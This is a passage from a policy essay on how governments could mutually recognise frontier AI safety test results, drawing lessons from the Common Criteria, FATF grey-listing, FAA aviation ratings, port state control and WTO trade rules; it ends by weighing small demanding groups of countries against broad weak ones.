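The Common Criteria is a standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, and a country may join without issuing any itself.

Countries that issue certificates are checked by their peers. Under the procedure of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (2004), certifiers from other members, each with at least two years' experience, form a "shadow" team. The team studies the national scheme's documents and then spends two weeks with its staff.

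The members nevertheless narrowed what they accept. Evaluations come in seven levels of thoroughness, and until 2014 members recognised certificates up to level 4. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, members now generally recognise certificates only up to level 2, unless the evaluator used a collaborative protection profile. This is a set of security requirements that governments, vendors and laboratories write together for one type of product.

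Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement wanted "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results", according to its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). All agreed that shared profiles would help, but two objected to the limit at level 2. The limit makes sense if more thorough evaluations leave more to the evaluator's judgement, since two good laboratories can then disagree. It also meant that vendors who paid for a more thorough evaluation got less foreign recognition for the extra work. Some European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves under a separate agreement.

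Based on both arrangements, the twelve countries could accept a score if the laboratory ran the current edition of the test and supplied complete logs, if its latest proficiency test supported its claimed uncertainty, and if reviewers had passed its country's system within the past two years. They should begin with the part of the test that fixes prompts and settings, because laboratories can reproduce its results. Scores that depend on how well the staff drew out a model's abilities are more like a level 4 certificate, and countries may want to see a second laboratory's result before accepting them.

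Suppose seven countries each test the same nine frontier models in a year. At €200,000 a test, an invented price, the 63 tests cost €12.6 million. If the countries accept one another's results and repeat only one test in five, they need about 11 tests, which cost €2.2 million. Developers also benefit because they support 11 tests instead of 63 and can plan each release around one date. As with pesticides, each country would accept the score but decide for itself about the release.

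### What grey-listing costs a country

A country can also lose money without any government imposing a penalty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has no sanctions of its own to restrict commercial finance, as Lawfare notes. Three times a year it updates a "grey list" of countries that have serious faults and have promised to fix them, and a "black list" of uncooperative countries. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks and investors enforce FATF's standards by cutting back their business with listed countries.

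Researchers disagree about how much being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) costs a country. Morse found that listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities by about 16%. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large fall in capital inflows, averaging 7.6% of GDP according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. But Balakina and colleagues, as summarized by the EU Tax Observatory, found no statistically significant effect of blacklisting in a study of 126 countries. Morris, Howell and de Koker (2021), in *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting*, found negative correlations mainly in 2008–2015 and warned against reading them as cause and effect.

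*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) offers three possible reasons for the disagreement about the effects of FATF listing. First, FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, which also deters investors, so a simple comparison attributes the effects of weak institutions to the list. Second, banks may pull out before the listing, after hearing that a review went badly. Third, annual figures blur a change that happens within one quarter.

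One study used quarterly data from 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed. The researchers first used machine learning to choose which of many economic conditions to control for, and found that inflows around the listing were lower than expected by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. They then looked for a sudden break at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. They suggest that publication itself tightens the limits because many banks feed the official list into their compliance software.

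This is probably the most careful estimate, and it is at most a third of Kida and Paetzold's. It covers only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have arrived as cryptocurrency. Lagarda and Verastegui did not try to measure whether grey-listing reduces money laundering.

Their result for countries that leave the list is more worrying, because inflows recovered by only 40–70%. If listing costs a country 2% of quarterly GDP, reform therefore recovers between 0.8 and 1.4 points, and the country keeps losing the other 0.6 to 1.2 points after it has fixed the fault. A government that expects this has less reason to reform. An AI secretariat that publishes a country's failure should announce the correction just as prominently and ask the other governments to restore acceptance on a fixed day.

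AI has no close equivalent of the banks' software. Insurers, cloud companies and large corporate customers could refuse a model that a suspended laboratory had tested, but few now have a procedure for doing so. Publication would probably affect AI developers less than grey-listing affects borrowers, at least at first.

### Aviation downgrades

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies a more direct penalty. It assesses the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats jointly with American airlines, using international standards instead of its own. A country that falls short gets a Category 2 rating. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, the rating means that the country's laws are inadequate or that its authority lacks, for example, trained staff, inspection procedures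 or a way to resolve safety problems.

The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights but couldn't add any, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own names. The FAA combined this penalty with help. It sent experts to Mexico several times and restored the higher rating in September 2023, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Regaining the rating took 28 months, much longer than a frontier AI model would stay current.

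The head of Mexico's air transport chamber told Skift that the country's safety rating downgrade had cost its airlines more than a billion dollars. She represented those airlines, so the figure is best treated as an upper guess. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) compared six downgraded countries with 12 others from 1994 to 2018. It estimated that a downgrade reduced passenger numbers by 22.7%, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 42% to a rise of about 3%.

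They also cite an earlier study of the Philippines, which found that the American downgrade had little effect on tourism but that the European Union's later ban on the country's airlines clearly reduced it. The difference is plausible because a downgrade only prevents airlines from expanding service, while a ban stops their flights.

American airlines gained when the FAA penalized Mexico's aviation regulator. Aviación al Día (2022) reported a study which found that their share of international traffic was above its levels up to 2019, mainly because only they could expand on routes between the two countries. This doesn't prove that the FAA was helping them, but a government will have trouble persuading anyone that it acted only for safety when its penalty benefits its own companies. Among the twelve countries, the two with frontier developers should therefore take no part in decisions about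 each other.

### Inspecting the ship instead of the flag

A downgrade punishes every airline from a country, including the careful ones, whereas ports can act against individual ships. The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, is supposed to make sure the ship is safe, but some flag states collect the registration fees and inspect very little. The ports that a ship visits can therefore inspect it and detain it until the owner repairs serious faults. Under major shipping treaties, ports must also treat ships from countries outside the treaty no more favourably than ships from member countries, so a flag state can't free its ships from the rules by refusing to join.

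Ports in a region share their inspection results. Members of the Tokyo agreement, which covers Asia and the Pacific, made 35,546 inspections of 19,980 ships in 2025, according to IAPH's *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. The Paris MoU (2026), which covers Europe and the North Atlantic, reported that inspectors detained ships in 4.18% of inspections in 2025, up from 4.03% in 2024, and that ports banned 19 ships.

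The Paris group also ranks flag states with at least 30 inspections over three years on white, grey and black lists (Paris MoU). The limits on its black list fit a formula that allows for bad luck. A flag with *n* inspections goes on the list if its ships have more detentions than about

0.07*n* + 0.5 + 1.645√(0.07 × 0.93 × *n*).

Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives a limit of 15 detentions. Inspectors detained them 44 times, or in 32% of inspections, the worst record of the ten flags on the list (Paris MoU). Careful owners are rewarded with fewer routine inspections. A low-risk ship can go two to three years between them, while a high-risk ship is due for one about every six months.

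The Tokyo group credits its inspections with reducing accidents and points to a strong correlation between accident and detention rates. Better ships and stricter insurers could produce the same pattern. Some flags still have very poor records, which shows that the system hasn't forced lax governments to reform. But it does let other countries protect themselves, which for AI may be more useful than forcing reform.

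Applied to AI, the method would attach the condition to the model. Suppose a developer's home country exempts it from the cyberattack test. The other eleven countries could refuse the model until a recognised laboratory in any country had tested it. The developer could then enter all eleven markets by paying for one test, without waiting for its own government to end the exemption. A statistical black list of countries wouldn't work, because nine models a year are too few.

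Governments can apply the condition first to what they buy and later to what is sold to the public. The Paris Declaration leaves room for this because its signatories say that "clear incentives" can encourage developers to put safety first, though they don't specify any (Government of the Netherlands). Refusing market access is harder than detaining a ship, because customers can reach a model through a foreign website. A government can still act against the developer's local sales, contracts and payments. It can do very little about a model that anyone can download and run at home, so testing such a model isn't of much use unless it happens before release.

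### What trade rules allow

A government that closes its market to untested AI models may face a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers goods, such as a robot with a model inside. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, which falls under a separate agreement. A cautious drafter would try to write rules that satisfy both agreements.

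Under the agreement on goods, a technical rule may not favour domestic products over foreign ones or one member's products over another's, and it may not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate purpose such as safety or national security. The services agreement also bans favouring one member over another, but it requires a country to treat foreign suppliers like domestic ones only in sectors the country has agreed to open. The hypothetical country that exempts its home developer while testing foreign models could therefore be breaking trade rules as well as the shared standard, and a foreign competitor has more reason to complain than any inspector does.

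Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, which gives governments some protection. But a standard that twelve countries wrote for themselves may not count as international. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body decided that an agreement on dolphin-safe tuna fishing did not qualify, because new countries could join only by invitation. The twelve should therefore let any WTO member join on published terms.

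Acceptance of test results is easier to defend under trade rules. The agreement on goods requires members to accept one another's test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the tests give equivalent assurance. A country that recognises some foreign service suppliers must also give other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate the same treatment. So the twelve could refuse a Brazilian laboratory that failed a proficiency test, but they would struggle to justify refusing to let it take one.

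Public procurement is easier to defend because the WTO's procurement agreement binds only the governments that joined it and allows necessary safety measures. Governments can also invoke their essential security interests, within limits. A WTO panel rejected that defence of American steel tariffs in 2022. Such disputes take years, so retaliation by a large country is probably the more immediate risk for a small one.

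### Objections to penalties

**Penalties discourage honesty.** Suppose a laboratory discovers that it tested two models badly. If it reports this, its country pays a penalty *R*. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that reviewers will find out, and then the country pays *H*. Honesty is cheaper only if

*R* < 0.3*H*.

If the penalties for confessing a mistake and concealing it are the same, the laboratory does better by keeping quiet. The penalty for concealment has to be more than three times the penalty for confession, and since governments seldom agree to very large penalties, the practical course is to keep the penalty for confession close to zero. A country that reports its own mistake and repeats the test within a month should face no penalty beyond the embarrassment of having its false score removed from the shared record.

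**Penalties discourage membership.** In the earlier payoff model, a higher penalty can lead a country that would have joined and pretended to comply to stay out instead. Accepted test results help counter this by making membership more valuable. The port method also helps, because staying out gains a country's developers nothing when other countries require the same test of them anyway.

**Powerful states can escape listing.** *Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024), a chapter on FATF's lists, argues that the listing process is biased and disproportionately affects developing countries. The EU's experience with its own list supports at least part of this complaint. In February 2019 the European Commission proposed a money-laundering list of 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The Saudi and American governments protested, and EU member states unanimously rejected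 the list the following month. A rule that automatically triggers the same response after a published finding gives governments less opportunity to spare a powerful friend. They will still be tempted to, and the friend may threaten to leave.

**Rules can protect incumbents.** A €200,000 test is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model, but it could stop a small competitor. The countries can limit the damage by testing only the most capable models and paying for the tests from a common fund. The harm from delay is harder to remove, because an established company can keep selling its old model while it waits for a score, but a new company may have no other product. Laboratories should test small developers' models in the order they arrive, and should have to disclose publicly when they miss their own deadlines.

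### The United States and China

The fifth objection is that a government may refuse outside control on principle. The United States and China have each said something similar, and neither signed the September call or the Paris Declaration.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. A month earlier, President Donald Trump had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules discriminated against American companies. The American testing body still takes part in the Network's technical work, so the United States seems to object more to foreign authority than to shared methods.

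China, by contrast, has called for a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports a risk-based testing system but opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. These American and Chinese statements predate the two declarations, so they don't explain either government's decision not to sign.

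Sovereignty is a strong objection to a foreign body that can order a national laboratory to open its files or stop a company from releasing a model at home, but a much weaker one to a condition on sales abroad. A country that claims the right to decide what its own companies do can hardly deny other countries the right to decide what enters their markets. China's 2023 initiative itself says that companies should obey the laws of the countries they supply with AI. The United States has long applied the same principle through the FAA's ratings.

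American companies may also comply without their government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, and they want customers in Britain, France, Japan and Canada. Washington could use tariffs to penalize those four governments for complying, or could forbid companies to show unreleased models to foreign testers. It would have less reason to do either if an American laboratory could run the test and other countries accepted the score. The same offer should be open to a Chinese laboratory that passes the same checks, though security agencies on all sides would slow the process.

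### A small demanding group or a broad weak one

A larger group controls a larger market, but it usually has to lower its demands to get everyone to agree. A developer that skips a test can expect to lose roughly the value of its sales in the group multiplied by the chance that the group will actually refuse the model. All the figures below are invented.

| | Small demanding group | Broad weak group |
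|---|---:|---:|
| Countries | 5 | 12 |
| Sales over the model's life | €80 million | €200 million |
| Chance of refusing an untested model | 90% | 20% |
| Expected loss from skipping the test | €72 million | €40 million |

If testing, delay and extra safeguards cost the developer €50 million, it complies with the small group and ignores the broad one. The broad group would do better if it refused untested models more than 25% of the time, so its size is an advantage even with modest enforcement. The small group is weaker if its market is too small. If sales there were worth only €50 million, the developer would skip the test even with a 90% chance of refusal.

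Which countries belong therefore matters more than how many. Five countries can get a model tested and repaired for everyone if one of them has a large market or is home to a frontier developer, since a developer that fixes a fault will often fix it in the version it sells elsewhere. Five small importers probably can't. The 21 countries behind the September call had a large combined market but no agreed test, while the nine governments in Paris have fewer customers, but several have working laboratories.

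The older arrangements offer some support for starting small. OECD members built their system for chemical data among themselves, then opened it to non-members, seven of which, including Brazil, India and South Africa, took part fully by 2020. The Common Criteria members, by contrast, cut back what they recognised after they had joined. These are only two cases, and both involve products that change more slowly than AI models.

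A small group can also turn into a club that keeps competitors out. To prevent this, five founding countries that start early should publish their entry conditions on the first day, help poorer applicants meet them, and give new members the same vote as the founders. They should also put their own laboratories through the entry review before they examine anyone else's.
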